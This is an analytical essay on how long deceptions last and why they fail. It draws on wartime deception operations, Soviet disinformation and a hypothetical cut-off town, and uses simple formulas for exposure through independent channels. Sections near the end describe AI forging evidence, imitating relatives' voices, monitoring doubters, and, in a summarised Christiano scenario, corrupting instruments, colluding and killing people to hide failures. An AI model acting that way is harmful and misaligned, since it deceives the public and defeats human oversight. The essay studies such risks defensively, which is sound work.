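How long these secrets and lies lasted depended mainly on how soon outsiders could check the physical evidence, rather than on how skilfully anyone lied. Chernobyl was exposed quickly because Swedish detectors were already running when the fallout arrived. Other deceptions lasted longer because *Stern* kept its diaries from historians, the Soviet Union kept foreign scientists out of Sverdlovsk, and hardly anybody measured exhaust on the open road. In three of the cases, useful evidence came from people who had collected it for another purpose, such as forecasting the weather or defending diesel cars. Deceivers have trouble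 planning for such observers because they aren't investigating the deception.

But he can choose what to lie about. The table sorts some claims the organisation might make to the residents of the invented town.

| What differs | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The bridge outside town has collapsed | A bridge in the capital has collapsed |
| Time | The reservoir is empty | The reservoir was empty one day last March |
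| Visibility | Everyone in the next town has left | Cancer in the next town has doubled |
| Subject | Soldiers have blocked the road | The soldiers would have attacked us |

People with trusted friends far away can more easily check claims about distant places, but the residents' calls all go through the organisation. Claims about the past get harder to check as evidence disappears, although gravestones and autopsy notes can survive an official's attempt to remove the records.

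A claim about rates can be false without anyone noticing in daily life. Suppose 20 people in 10,000 normally get a certain cancer each year, and the organisation announces that the rate in the next town has risen to 40 in 10,000. Someone who knows 150 people there would expect to hear of 0.3 cases a year if the claim were false and 0.6 if it were true. Even if it were true, she would have a 55% chance of hearing of none that year. A hospital clerk who could count all the cases would easily see the difference.

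Intentions are the hardest to check because they may leave no trace until somebody acts on them. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection using the example of an AI that lies about having a goal that would eventually destroy humanity. The reader saw no way for other facts to expose the lie until the AI began to pursue the goal. Military deceptions often hide intentions in the same way. In 1968 the Soviet troops around Czechoslovakia were real and visible, and the lie was about why they were there.

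By these standards, the evacuation story is a poor choice. The organisation could instead say that the next town's water contains an odourless poison and that its mayor is hiding this. Seeing people in the streets and bread in the shops would not contradict that story, so a visitor would need a laboratory test to refute it.

### One walker a day

If the organisation keeps the evacuation story, its main problem is the road. Let N be the number of residents, p the chance that a given resident sets out for the next town on a given day, r the share of walkers who get there and back, and b the share whose reports the neighbours believe. If the walkers act independently, the average time until a convincing report is:

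T = 1 / (N × p × r × b)

If each of 10,000 residents has a daily chance p of one in 10,000 of setting out, one person sets out on an average day. If nobody stops the walkers and everyone believes them, the lie lasts about a day. It has a 5% chance of surviving three days and a 0.1% chance of surviving a week. The earlier town example put the daily risk from walkers at 6%, which is equivalent to one walker a day with a 6% chance of being believed.

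| Walkers who set out | Share who get there and back | Share whom neighbours believe | Average time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | All | All | 1 day |
| One a day | All | 6% | 17 days |
| One every 100 days | All | All | 100 days |
| One every 100 days | All | 6% | 4.6 years |
| One every 100 days | One in ten | 6% | 46 years |

Fear of contamination could lower both p and b by this much. Because the factors multiply, lowering each one moderately makes the deception last a very long time. If leaving is impossible, p or r is zero and this kind of exposure never happens.

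However, the formula overstates how well the organisation can maintain the deception. A woman whose mother lives in the next town may go there even if she is very frightened. A report that most neighbours reject may still persuade two of them to look for themselves, so p may rise with each person who goes. Fear may also fade after months in which nobody falls ill.

Traffic in the other direction is a bigger problem. People in the next town know that nobody has evacuated them, so the story gives them no reason to stay at home. If they are as likely to make the walk as their neighbours, they double the number of people on the road, and each one who arrives shows that the story is false. To stop them, the organisation has to block the road or tell the next town a second lie. The two lies also have to be compatible, in case people from the two towns meet at the roadblock.

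### What AI can forge

An AI's messages cannot stop someone who ignores them and goes to look in person. But most people check most claims by looking at photographs, videos or documents, and AI can now forge all of these.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) argues that recordings help to keep speakers honest, which matters because much of what anyone knows comes from what others say. A recording can show afterwards that somebody lied, and the chance of having been recorded gives a speaker a reason to tell the truth even if he has no goodwill. Rini calls this an "epistemic backstop". If anyone can produce a convincing fake, a recording no longer settles whether somebody lied, and liars have less reason to fear being recorded.

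Some philosophers reply that this misunderstands why people trust recordings. Photographers have faked pictures since the nineteenth century, and a picture was never much more reliable than the people who took it, kept it and vouched for it. On this view, convincing fakes do limited damage as long as people know which sources are usually honest. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in US Elections*, also doubts that deepfakes are an especially good way to produce believable political misinformation, and disputes Rini's account of what happens when they become common.

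The reply is persuasive for a country with competing newspapers, courts and archives. If someone forged a video of an evacuated town, a reporter would soon go there and show that people still lived in it. The reply is less persuasive for the invented town, because residents receive every distant recording through the organisation and have no independent source to prefer. Rini's backstop would also be weak there. If a walker films the busy shops, the people she shows the film to will know that an AI could have made it, so she would do better to bring her cousin home with her.

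Forged measurements have similar limits. Stuxnet, the computer worm described earlier, made a control panel look normal while centrifuges were breaking, but someone on the factory floor could still count the broken ones. An AI forging a satellite picture to show the next town without cars would have to get the shadows right for the hour and the clouds right for the day, which it could probably do. But it could not change the picture another company's satellite took that afternoon unless the deceiver also controlled that company. The airport's wind records from 1979 were similarly safe because a copy was in Colorado.

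AI may be more useful to a forger for finding what he has overlooked. Yudkowsky writes that people often fail to imagine all the facts they would need to distort. With an AI trained on the history of papermaking, Kujau could have learned about whiteners, Perlon and polyester before he bought his materials, and he could have used it to check every diary entry against Hitler's known movements. He would still have had to find enough unused pre-war paper, thread and gauze for 62 volumes. Each purchase would have cost money and involved a seller who might remember him.

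The same knowledge helps investigators. Someone who would never have thought of testing the thread in a binding can ask an AI what to test. Kujau had to avoid every material that might date his work, because an investigator needed to find only one. For physical objects, easy access to expertise therefore probably helps the investigator more than the forger, provided the investigator can get a sample. An owner can prevent that for a long time, as *Stern* did.

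### Staging what people see

To change what people see for themselves, a deceiver has to change physical things. Volkswagen did this through the software that controlled its engines, and an AI could do the same with any machine it controls. If it ran the power grid, it could switch off the next town's street lamps. If it ran a sensor, it could report contamination that does not exist. It could not control bakers, dogs or smoking chimneys through a network, so the organisation would need people or robots to deal with them.

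The organisation could stage the disaster only where residents are likely to look, just as Volkswagen cleaned the exhaust only when it expected somebody to measure it. A barrier 5 km down the road, with abandoned cars and a few figures in protective suits, might turn most walkers back and give them something frightening to describe at home. Using robots instead of people in the suits would remove the risk of an actor telling a relative about the deception. The scene would not stop a walker who left the road and crossed the fields, and the organisation could not cover every field without a much larger force.

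## Deceivers who control every channel

A walker who crosses the fields threatens the organisation because it can't control what she sees. R. V. Jones, the scientist after whom the U.S. Army names its dilemma about channels, discussed how to avoid being deceived in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters. He compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. The service opens as many channels as it can, and its opponent tries to block them or to send false signals through as many as possible, preferably signals that agree with each other. Jones advised the service to add channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that a false signal would have to match a genuine one in more detail.

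### Counting free channels

If the targets have k free channels, meaning uncontrolled ones, and each independently has a chance d of revealing the truth in a given month, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − d)^k

For several months, the exponent becomes k times the number of months. If d is 10%, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| Free channels | Within a month | Within a year |
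|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 27% | 98% |
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A deceiver who takes over seven of ten channels cuts the risk of exposure in the first month by more than half, but will almost certainly fail within a year. To keep the deception going for years, he needs to control all ten.

Channels that share a source count as one channel. If ten newspapers print the same agency's reports from a foreign capital, anyone who fools the agency fools all ten, and the monthly chance of exposure is 10% rather than 65%. Jones also pointed out that each channel is a chain of links. At Bletchley Park, a German signal passed through radio operators, codebreakers and editors before it reached him. A deceiver who captures a link that several channels share can corrupt them all.

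Hidden shared sources also explain why a story gets more convincing with each channel the deceiver controls. Suppose an officer gives a rumoured invasion a 10% chance of being real. A spy's report, an intercepted radio message, a diplomat's remark and a photograph then support it, and he thinks each one triples the odds. If he treats them as independent, he multiplies the odds by 81 and ends up 90% sure. If he knew that all four came from one source, he would triple the odds only once and be 25% sure.

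The chance d depends on the targets as well as the channel, because they have to recognise the truth when it arrives. Jones recalled that British experts on chemical warfare dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because they did not know the substances involved. An outsider who sees the original evidence can check how many separate sources a conclusion has. In an example Jones gave, the American chiefs of staff suspected in December 1943 that the Germans had invented the threat of flying bombs to distract Britain from preparing the Normandy landings. They sent a mathematician, H. P. Robertson, to go through all of Jones's evidence, and within an hour it convinced him that the threat was real.

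### An army in south-east England

By 1944 MI5, Britain's security service, had caught every German spy in the country, according to Christopher Turner, a former CIA officer. It used some of them to send false reports to Germany, in what the British called the Double-Cross System. Decrypted German messages supported MI5's belief that it had missed nobody. German commanders thought they had several agents in Britain, but MI5 controlled them all.

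The most famous of these double agents, Juan Pujol, known as Garbo, had begun by inventing reports about Britain without having been there. According to London Review of Books' *Double Cross*, he told the Abwehr, German military intelligence, that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and he described large naval manoeuvres on Lake Windermere. The Abwehr had no honest source in Britain to ask, and apparently saw little wrong with the reports. The British codebreakers who intercepted them knew the country, so they noticed at once how odd the reports were.

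Operation Fortitude used the double agents to support an imaginary First US Army Group, which was supposedly waiting in south-east England to land near Calais. Its commander was General George Patton, whom Hitler considered the Allies' best general. The Allies gave the Germans evidence of this army through every channel they might use:

| German source of information | What the Allies did |
|---|---|
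| Spies in Britain | Controlled their reports |
| Intercepted radio traffic | Transmitted blocks of random words to imitate coded messages |
| Aerial photographs | Put out inflatable tanks and canvas landing craft |
| Diplomatic gossip | Planted leaks |
| Allied bombing of the French coast | Bombed the Calais area more heavily than Normandy |

Turner thinks the Germans believed the story partly because they had assembled it themselves from scraps. Garbo alone sent 500 wordy reports in the five months before the landings, more than three a day, which left the Abwehr less time to check each one.

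The dummies contributed little. The Germans glimpsed a few of the landing craft from a distance and never saw the rest, because their air force had lost so heavily over Britain in early 1944 that it could no longer reconnoitre properly. They had therefore lost the channel most likely to reveal that the army did not exist.

The Allies could also correct the story as they went. In late April the Germans still thought General Omar Bradley led the army group, but he was busy with the real invasion. In May two double agents reported that Patton had taken over. The deceivers then learned from decrypted messages what the Germans made of such reports.

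Nobody could hide the landings of 6 June, so the double agents called them a diversion and reported that Patton's army was still in England. As many as 22 German divisions stayed near Calais for several weeks, which was long enough for the deception to achieve its purpose.

### A resistance movement run by the secret police

Fortitude needed to last for months, but a Soviet operation in the 1920s deceived political exiles for about five years. More than a million opponents of the Bolsheviks had left Russia after losing the civil war, and some were planning to return by force. From late 1921 or early 1922, the Soviet secret police offered them an ally, an underground monarchist organisation inside Russia code-named "the Trust". Historians disagree about whether the police invented this group or took over a real one (Roth, 2025, *The Trust*). The group's envoys told the exiles that communism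 was already crumbling from within. They warned that terrorism or a foreign invasion would only unite Russians behind the Bolsheviks, and urged the exiles to wait and leave everything to the Trust.

The chief envoy was Alexander Yakushev, a real monarchist who worked for the Soviet government. *The 'Trust' The History of a Soviet Provocation Operation* (Wraga, 1950), written by a former head of Polish intelligence's Russian desk, describes how the police recruited him. On a trip abroad, Yakushev talked freely to another monarchist, who described the conversation in a letter sent by ordinary post. The police obtained a copy and arrested Yakushev on his return. A court sentenced him to death, and he spent months awaiting execution. By then he hated the exiles whose carelessness had led to his arrest, and the police persuaded him that he could serve Russia by keeping them harmless.

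The Trust survived largely by controlling the routes into and out of Russia. Diplomatic couriers carried letters, and one of them, an Estonian press attaché, worked for the police. People crossed the border at "windows" that the police guarded. The police also gave the Polish, British, Estonian and Finnish intelligence services forged reports with enough accurate detail to be believable. If those services had compared notes, the reports might have seemed to confirm one another, although one office in Moscow had written them all.

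The police could control what a visitor saw. Vasily Shulgin, an exiled journalist, secretly crossed into Russia in December 1925 to look for his missing son. The Trust escorted him around the country and showed him signs of a growing resistance, and he left convinced that Russia was reviving. When Yakushev suggested that he write a book about the trip, Shulgin worried that he might accidentally betray the Trust. Yakushev offered to have the Trust check the manuscript, so the secret police edited the book before it came out in 1927.

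The Trust also did real favours. N. N. Bunakov, who represented an exiled general in Helsinki, doubted Yakushev until the Trust got Bunakov's brother out of Russia. A month later, in September 1925, Bunakov attended the meeting where Yakushev persuaded the British spy Sidney Reilly to make a short visit to Russia. Reilly crossed the border through one of the Trust's "windows" and never came back.

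Each arrest made the Trust less believable to the exiles, the kind of loss that Axelrod's model weighs against what the deceiver gains. The police had already used a related false organisation to lure home Boris Savinkov, a prominent exile, in 1924. Harris (1985), in *The Trust*, dates the growing distrust to 1926. Some exiles had never believed in the Trust. General Wrangel's political adviser thought Yakushev's story sounded rehearsed, and Wrangel refused to meet the Trust's envoys. According to Harris, General Kutepov always sent some of his agents into Russia without telling the Trust, which gave him a channel it had not arranged.

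The deception ended on 13 April 1927, when Eduard Opperput, a police agent who managed the Trust's money, fled to Finland and revealed who ran it. His flight may itself have been a deception. Some exiles suspected that the police had sent him to close a failing operation in the most demoralising way possible, and he reportedly worked for the Soviets in China a year later.

Historians also doubt how well the Trust worked. Soviet writers began to celebrate it as a triumph only in the 1960s, often in half-fictional books that later accounts relied on. The historian Richard Spence, whom Roth discusses, found complaints of too few resources and pleas to keep the operation going in internal reports from 1924 and 1925. He argues that the secret police never controlled the exiles and that Reilly did not believe in the Trust at all. Roth replies that Reilly walked into the trap anyway, and that the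 police mainly needed to delay attacks while the new government recovered from the war. Roth's reply seems right, but the Trust is then better evidence that a deceiver can keep opponents hesitating than that he can make them all believe him.

### Eleven radios in one office

In March 1942 the Germans in the occupied Netherlands captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which armed resistance groups, and made him keep transmitting. According to Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of a memoir by Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, Lauwers was supposed to garble every sixteenth letter. If he left the errors out, London would know that the Germans had caught him. He left them out, but London replied as usual and three days later ordered him to prepare for a parachute drop.

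The Germans met that aircraft and almost 200 more drops of men and supplies over the next 20 months. They received 54 agents this way, about fifty of whom died. The agents brought more radios and codes, and by November 1943 Giskes was running 11 radio links with London. SOE thought it had many separate sources in the Netherlands, but he controlled nearly all of them.

Giskes also planted false evidence where London might check. He had Dutch newspapers report sabotage that never happened, blew up a barge full of junk in Rotterdam, and sent some shot-down British airmen home through Spain with German agents secretly escorting them. He also got feedback over the radios, because every time London announced another drop, he knew it still believed him.

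His control was far from complete, and many warnings reached London. Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, later recalled noticing that the Dutch messages contained none of the coding mistakes that hurried agents made in other countries. He sent one operator a message so garbled that a real agent should not have been able to read it, and the reply showed that somebody had read it. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but SOE took no action for months. Aircrews noticed that they met no resistance on the way to the Dutch drop zones and came under heavy fire on the way home. The air force stopped the flights after May because it was losing too many planes.

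The same trick had failed against MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, a captured MI6 operator also left out his security check, and MI6 broke off contact. The economist Hugh van der Mandele suggests that SOE's Dutch section suffered from "tunnel vision", a reluctance to consider anything but the outcome it hoped for, and notes that other SOE sections also missed such signs. In the formula's terms, SOE had a few free channels but had let d fall close to zero.

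In the autumn of 1943 two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Johan Ubbink, escaped from prison and reached Switzerland. Giskes used one of his radios to tell London that they had joined the Germans, and the British locked them up when they reached Britain. But this did not save the operation. The CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a note on captured German papers, shows that on 24 November, after more prisoners had escaped, Giskes called its prospects practically hopeless. He sent London a mocking farewell the following April. The CIA found that in his memoir he had probably polished the wording and got some of the dates wrong, so other details that come only from him may also be unreliable.

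### Victory news in Brazil

Soldiers and spies have professional reasons to be suspicious, and their headquarters can compare reports. Japanese immigrants in Brazil had neither advantage, and after 1945 a large part of the community believed that Japan had won the war.

No single deceiver controlled the news that reached Japanese immigrants in Brazil. The Brazilian government banned foreign-language newspapers in mid-1941. An immigrant interviewed for Discover Nikkei's *Winners and losers* recalled that the vast majority of the Japanese knew no Portuguese, so shortwave radio became their only source of news from Japan. According to Discover Nikkei's *Exodus of Japanese Immigrants in South America*, Tokyo's station kept repeating military announcements that implied victory. National Diet Library's *Kachigumi and Makegumi* adds that even immigrants who could read Portuguese dismissed the Brazilian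 papers as Allied propaganda, and did not suspect Tokyo of the same. They had reasons to distrust Brazil, where the authorities had frozen Japanese property during the war and given families in the port of Santos 24 hours to leave.

On 14 August 1945, Japanese immigrants in Brazil could hear Tokyo's own broadcast accepting defeat. They were stunned at first, but within weeks many had decided that the news was a trick and that Japan had won. Discover Nikkei's *Information on Victory as Fake News* puts the share of believers, known as the *kachigumi* or "victory group", at 80%, but gives no source. Belief was strongest in remote settlements. Some Japanese in Hawaii and Peru, and some prisoners of war, reached the same conclusion. Like the immigrants in Brazil, they could not see Japan's burnt cities.

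False news soon filled the gap. Underground newspapers reported that Japanese troops had landed in California and would soon march on New York, according to *Accepting defeat* in Maclean's. In January 1946 a secretly circulated handwritten newsletter, marked to be kept from foreigners, announced that Japan had freed Asia from Britain and America. A young man from the settlement that produced it treasured his copies for 70 years, so at least some of the people who spread the news probably believed it. Others were swindlers who sold immigrants yen notes that had become worthless. In September 1945 people hurried to Santos from far inland because of a rumour that a Japanese warship was bringing a delegation to comfort them.

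Community leaders who accepted the defeat tried to correct this. In October they received, through the Red Cross, a copy of the emperor's announcement ending the war and a message from the foreign minister. The believers called them traitors. The leaders' organiser, Chibata Miyakoshi, had planned to explain the documents in person in the remote settlements, but he feared an attack and sent printed copies instead.

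Shindo Renmei, the largest society of immigrants who believed Japan had won the war, grew out of a group that a former officer founded in 1944 to stop immigrants from producing goods he thought helped the enemy. From March 1946, extremists who believed in the victory began to kill people who accepted the defeat. They first killed the director of a farming cooperative, and their later victims included a retired Japanese army colonel. The murders gave anyone in a remote settlement who knew the truth good reason to keep quiet, so the believers could silence people without controlling any newspaper or radio station.

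New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2008) reports that the police responded by arresting tens of thousands of immigrants and shipping the leaders to a prison island, and that a constitutional ban on Japanese immigration failed by one vote. In July 1946 the head of São Paulo's state government invited about 600 representatives of the victory group to a meeting, where he tried and failed to convince them.

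The leaders who accepted the defeat then tried a channel that believers might find harder to dismiss. They gave the American consulate a list of 52 people, some of them jailed members of Shindo Renmei, with the addresses of relatives and friends in Japan who could write to them about conditions there. Postal service resumed in September 1946, Japanese radio encouraged listeners to write to Brazil, and 572 postcards left Japan that month. Everyone had received the same imperial announcement, so a believer could reject it once and for all as a forgery, but a postcard in a brother's handwriting gave each family a separate source.

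The killings ended in January 1947, the same month a Japanese-language newspaper that accepted the defeat began publishing. The arrests, the postcards and the newspaper came close together, and time was also passing, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The two sides remained divided until the mid-1950s.

### When the instruments report that all is well

In the Brazilian case, people in Japan knew the truth and could write letters. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people want, published a story in 2021 in which nobody who knows the truth is left to tell others. The deception begins without a plan, when people train AI systems to produce good results and the systems instead learn to produce reports that look good.

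In the story, AI first takes over factories, investment, auditing and weapons design. The work becomes too complicated for people to follow, so they judge it by its results. Early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a fraud, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake income. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, as long as they can corrupt its communications to make everything look fine.

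People fix these problems by adding cameras, satellites and audits of the auditors, and by penalising any system whose deception later comes to light. This works for years. But a deception that never comes to light carries no penalty, so the training rewards systems for ensuring that no trouble is ever reported. Volkswagen's engineers had the same aim when they programmed cars to pass a test. Meanwhile, AI systems design and build most of the new sensors and networks. Eventually they corrupt or destroy the instruments that could reveal a problem, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the records go on showing good news.

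In Christiano's story, which was not his main forecast, AI is harder to align, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that the story was around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. People in it also have much less time to solve such problems than he expected. The story is useful because it shows what would have to be true for deceivers to control every channel.

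To control every channel, AI would have to run nearly all measurement. In 2026, people still read thermometers, take blood samples and walk through factories, and many instruments contain no AI. This could change gradually without anyone deciding to give up all independent measurement, because each replacement of an inspector or an old sensor with a cheaper automatic system may be sensible by itself.

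No independent instruments could remain either. This is hard to achieve, because old equipment often keeps working after people have forgotten why they installed it. Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout with stations it had built to monitor weapons tests. But independent observation may not expose a deception if people can't understand what they observe. In Christiano's story, an inspector can take apart a factory machine and still not know whether it makes household goods or weapons, so d is almost zero even though he has free access. This argument is less convincing for simple facts. A person needs no expert to notice that a neighbour has vanished or that a city has no water, so the deception would have to hide such things until people could no longer do anything about them.

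The systems would also have to fail together. If 100 cameras watch a site and each has an independent 99% chance of being under the deceiver's control, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is not. If all 100 run the same software and fail together, that chance is 1%. Adding cameras raises the chance only if they fail independently.

A reader asked Christiano why no security AI would earn a reward by exposing the others. He replied that people would train systems to explain risks, and that the story works only if the danger is too complicated for those systems to explain. In the story, watchdog systems keep raising alarms, but people can no longer tell real alarms from false ones and stop listening. Christiano thought that many systems with different goals might each prefer that humans stay deluded, and might bring that about with or without an explicit agreement. The story seems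 to depend most on this premise, which is also what Drexler and Yudkowsky dispute in their argument over collusion. If even a few capable systems gained from telling people the truth in terms they could check, people would have free channels again.

Even before they know who is right, people can keep some instruments that AI did not design, that share no software or network with the rest, and that measure things a person can understand. A few of these may be more useful for detecting a deception than thousands of extra cameras of the same make.

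### People who have lost most communications

When a war, a disaster or a government cuts people off, they come closer to having no free channels than most people ever will. The invented town is cut off in this way, and AI would give the organisation there two things that earlier deceivers lacked.

One is feedback on what each person believes. The Allies could read what German headquarters thought of Fortitude, but not what each officer thought. The organisation's AI could read every message a resident sends, notice that she has begun to doubt the evacuation, and have her cousin reassure her that evening. Residents who voice their doubts only in person might still give themselves away by going quiet online.

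The other is a false voice on every line. Giskes needed a captured radio, a code and often a prisoner's cooperation for each link, and Garbo's reports took skilled people many hours to write. An AI could answer thousands of calls at once in the voices of people the residents know. The deception is safest when the two people cannot meet, since a neighbour whose voice was imitated may deny the next morning that she ever called.

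Families could use security checks like SOE's. Relatives who have agreed on a secret word in person, and never sent it over the network, can ask for it on the phone. Shared memories are a weaker test, because an AI that has read years of the family's messages may know the answers. Relatives can also copy Marks and send something that the real person should not be able to answer, such as a question in a language that person never learned. An AI might answer it fluently, though a careful one would pretend not to understand. As SOE's failure shows, a check protects only people who are willing to accept what a failed check means.

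People could still talk face to face, and the organisation could not rewrite what they said. Talking would not by itself bring news from outside the town, but it would let people compare what they know, arrange a journey without the organisation knowing, and spread whatever the traveller found.

Travel can bring outside news if the traveller chooses the route. Opperput had to reach Finland, and the Dutch prisoners Switzerland, before others would learn what they knew. Shulgin travelled across Russia and learned nothing, because the people he was trying to assess had planned the trip. A resident who uses the organisation's map to find the best road to the next town gives the organisation the same chance to plan the trip.

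An independent foreign radio station is harder to control than a phone line because the organisation cannot enter its studio. The organisation can still jam the signal or imitate the station from a nearby transmitter. A listener with a directional aerial could notice that the imitation came from the wrong direction, but few people would think to check. Twenty households with radios still have only one source if they all listen to the same station. In Brazil, a true broadcast from the station people trusted most did not end the dispute.

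The channel formula gives a rough estimate of how much the false voices would help the organisation. Suppose the residents start with ten free channels, each with a 10% chance of revealing the truth in a given month. Eight are phone and internet connections to different people outside, and the other two are travel and radio. If AI takes over all eight connections, travel and radio still give a 92% chance of exposure within a year. If the organisation also frightens travellers and jams the radio, cutting the chance for each of those two channels to 1% a month, the risk of exposure falls to 21% in the first year but still reaches 91% over ten years.

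## Why exposure often fails to end belief

Exposure makes evidence available, but people must still hear of it, trust whoever presents it and give up the old belief before the deception collapses. Suppose 80% of the invented town's residents hear that a walker found the next town full of people. If 60% of those trust her, and 70% of those who trust her drop the evacuation story, only about 34% of the town stops believing it, even though each step worked for most of the people who reached it. A majority that has stopped believing may still carry on as before if its members don't know how many others have stopped too.

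### The AIDS story

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that often printed material from the KGB, published a letter from an unnamed "well-known American scientist". It claimed that the American military had created AIDS in weapons experiments at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. Little happened until 7 September 1985, when the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the story. According to the telegram, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, the aim was to make people abroad believe that a secret American experiment had got out of control. In October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the accusation, citing the *Patriot*. Similar articles had appeared in 13 countries by the end of 1985 and in 80 by July 1987, according to War Room.

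Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, gave the story a scientific form, claiming that the Americans had made the AIDS virus in 1977 by splicing together a sheep virus and a human one. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) pointed out that nobody had read the full genetic sequence of either virus until 1983 at the earliest, and that stored African blood samples showed AIDS was older than the supposed experiment. It also quoted the Soviet Union's own leading AIDS expert, Viktor Zhdanov. When a reporter asked him in 1986 whether the United States had developed the virus, he called the question ridiculous and added, "Perhaps it was the Martians."

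The rebuttals were sound, but they did not spread with the story. In one chain of copies that the State Department traced, each correction appeared in a country where the story had just been published, and newspapers elsewhere copied the story anyway. In October 1986 a London newspaper, the *Sunday Express*, interviewed Segal, and two other British papers refuted him within two weeks. A Spanish magazine published excerpts from the interview in November, and an Argentine newspaper copied the magazine on 1 February 1987. The Argentine paper printed a retraction on 7 February. At about the same time the Soviet news agency TASS reported the Argentine article as if the story had started there, and a Nigerian newspaper ran the TASS report that day.

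American pressure did more to stop the Soviet government than to change readers' minds. According to Hi-story Lessons, an American official threatened in the summer of 1987 to suspend scientific cooperation on AIDS unless the campaign ended. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) describes how Mikhail Gorbachev held up a marked copy of the State Department's report at a meeting that October and complained that it nourished hatred of his country. Three days later his government promised to disavow the story. Few people had read the report before he complained about it. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, admitted that the KGB was behind the articles.

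Many people went on believing that a government had made HIV. RAND's *Conspiracy Beliefs Among African Americans Deter Condom Use* (2005) reports a telephone survey of 500 African Americans. *Health conspiracy theories*, a research review, includes surveys by Russell and colleagues in several American cities. For *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto*, researchers asked 830 young South Africans where HIV came from.

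| Group | Belief | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 1992 | A government laboratory deliberately created the virus | 15% |
| Black adults in four US cities, 1999–2000 | The AIDS origin conspiracy theory | 28% |
| Black adults in three US cities, 2003 | The AIDS origin conspiracy theory | 34% |
| African Americans aged 15 to 44, published 2005 | AIDS came from a government laboratory | 27% |
| Adolescents in Soweto, 2010–2012 | HIV came from the US government | 2% |

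The rise between the second and third rows may partly reflect the change of cities. The KGB's campaign also doesn't account for all of these believers. The historian Douglas Selvage explains in the MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* that some gay Americans were already accusing their government in 1983, and that the KGB took up such rumours and added Fort Detrick. The surveys asked about a government laboratory in general, so they can't separate the KGB's influence from that of the earlier rumours.

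The accusation was plausible to many Black Americans because the Public Health Service had deceived Black men in the Tuskegee study. In the survey that RAND reported, only 37% said the government was telling the truth about AIDS, according to PRB. A denial from the American government was therefore least convincing to the people most inclined to believe the accusation. Zhdanov was a better witness, since he had nothing to gain by clearing the Americans, but few people in Chicago or Houston had heard of him. Primakov's admission proved that the KGB had spread the story, but a person can accept that and still think the story is true.

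A false belief can do great harm without being common if the people who hold it run a government. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa and his health minister came to accept several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the Fort Detrick one, and delayed effective treatment. The MIT Press Reader cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. Yet few of the adolescents surveyed in Soweto blamed the American government, and 45% were unsure where the virus came from.

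### Evidence from an untrustworthy source

On 13 April 1943 German radio announced that German troops had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in occupied Russia. It correctly blamed the Soviet secret police. In the spring of 1940, on orders from Stalin and his colleagues, they had shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners at Katyn and several other places. Two days after the broadcast, the Soviet government replied that the Germans had killed the men after capturing the area in 1941.

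The physical evidence supported the German account. The letters, diaries and newspapers in the dead men's pockets were dated no later than the spring of 1940, when the Soviets still held the forest. But the Germans controlled the graves and could have removed anything with a later date. They were also murdering Jews and Poles on a far larger scale, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wanted to split the Allies.

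Bayes' rule shows why the announcement alone proved little. Suppose a listener in London thought Soviet and German guilt equally likely. Goebbels would almost certainly have accused the Soviets if they were guilty (say a 90% chance), but he might well have accused them if the Germans were guilty (say an 80% chance). Hearing the accusation would raise the listener's estimate of Soviet guilt from 50% to only 53%. It would have risen to 90% if the accusation had come from a witness who had a 90% chance of blaming the Soviets if they were guilty and a 10% chance if they weren't.

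John Van Vliet, an American officer and prisoner of war, was such a witness. He expected a hoax when the Germans took him to the graves in May 1943, but changed his mind when he saw that the dead men's boots and uniforms were hardly worn. Another year in a prison camp would have worn them more. When he got home in 1945 he reported this to an American general, who classified the report as top secret, and it then disappeared. The British ambassador to the Polish government in exile had also concluded in 1943 that the Soviets were probably guilty, and his government kept that secret too. Both governments wanted Soviet help in the war, so the public heard nothing from the people it might have trusted.

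The Soviet government meanwhile produced its own evidence. After the Red Army recaptured Smolensk, a Soviet commission reported that it had found papers from later in 1940 and from 1941 on the bodies. Marko Markov, a Bulgarian doctor who had signed the findings of an international commission invited by the Germans, repudiated them at the Nuremberg trials in 1946, after a government under Soviet influence had arrested and tried him. The judges at Nuremberg left Katyn out of their verdict. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1952 that the Soviets were guilty, but by then the Cold War had given Americans a motive to accuse them.

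Gorbachev's government admitted responsibility for the Katyn massacre on 13 April 1990, exactly 47 years after the German broadcast about the graves. President Yeltsin released the execution order two years later. The admission was convincing because it went against the state's own interests, but that was also why the state had delayed it until 37 years after Stalin's death.

### When everyone doubts alone

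In communist Poland, the official account blamed the Germans for the Katyn massacre, but a great many people knew or suspected that the Soviets were responsible. In July 1981 activists put up a memorial in a Warsaw cemetery with the inscription "Katyń 1940". The date implicated the Soviets, because the Germans did not reach the forest until 1941. The secret police removed the memorial that night. Most visitors would have learned nothing new about the murders from it, but they would have seen other people reading the same accusation.

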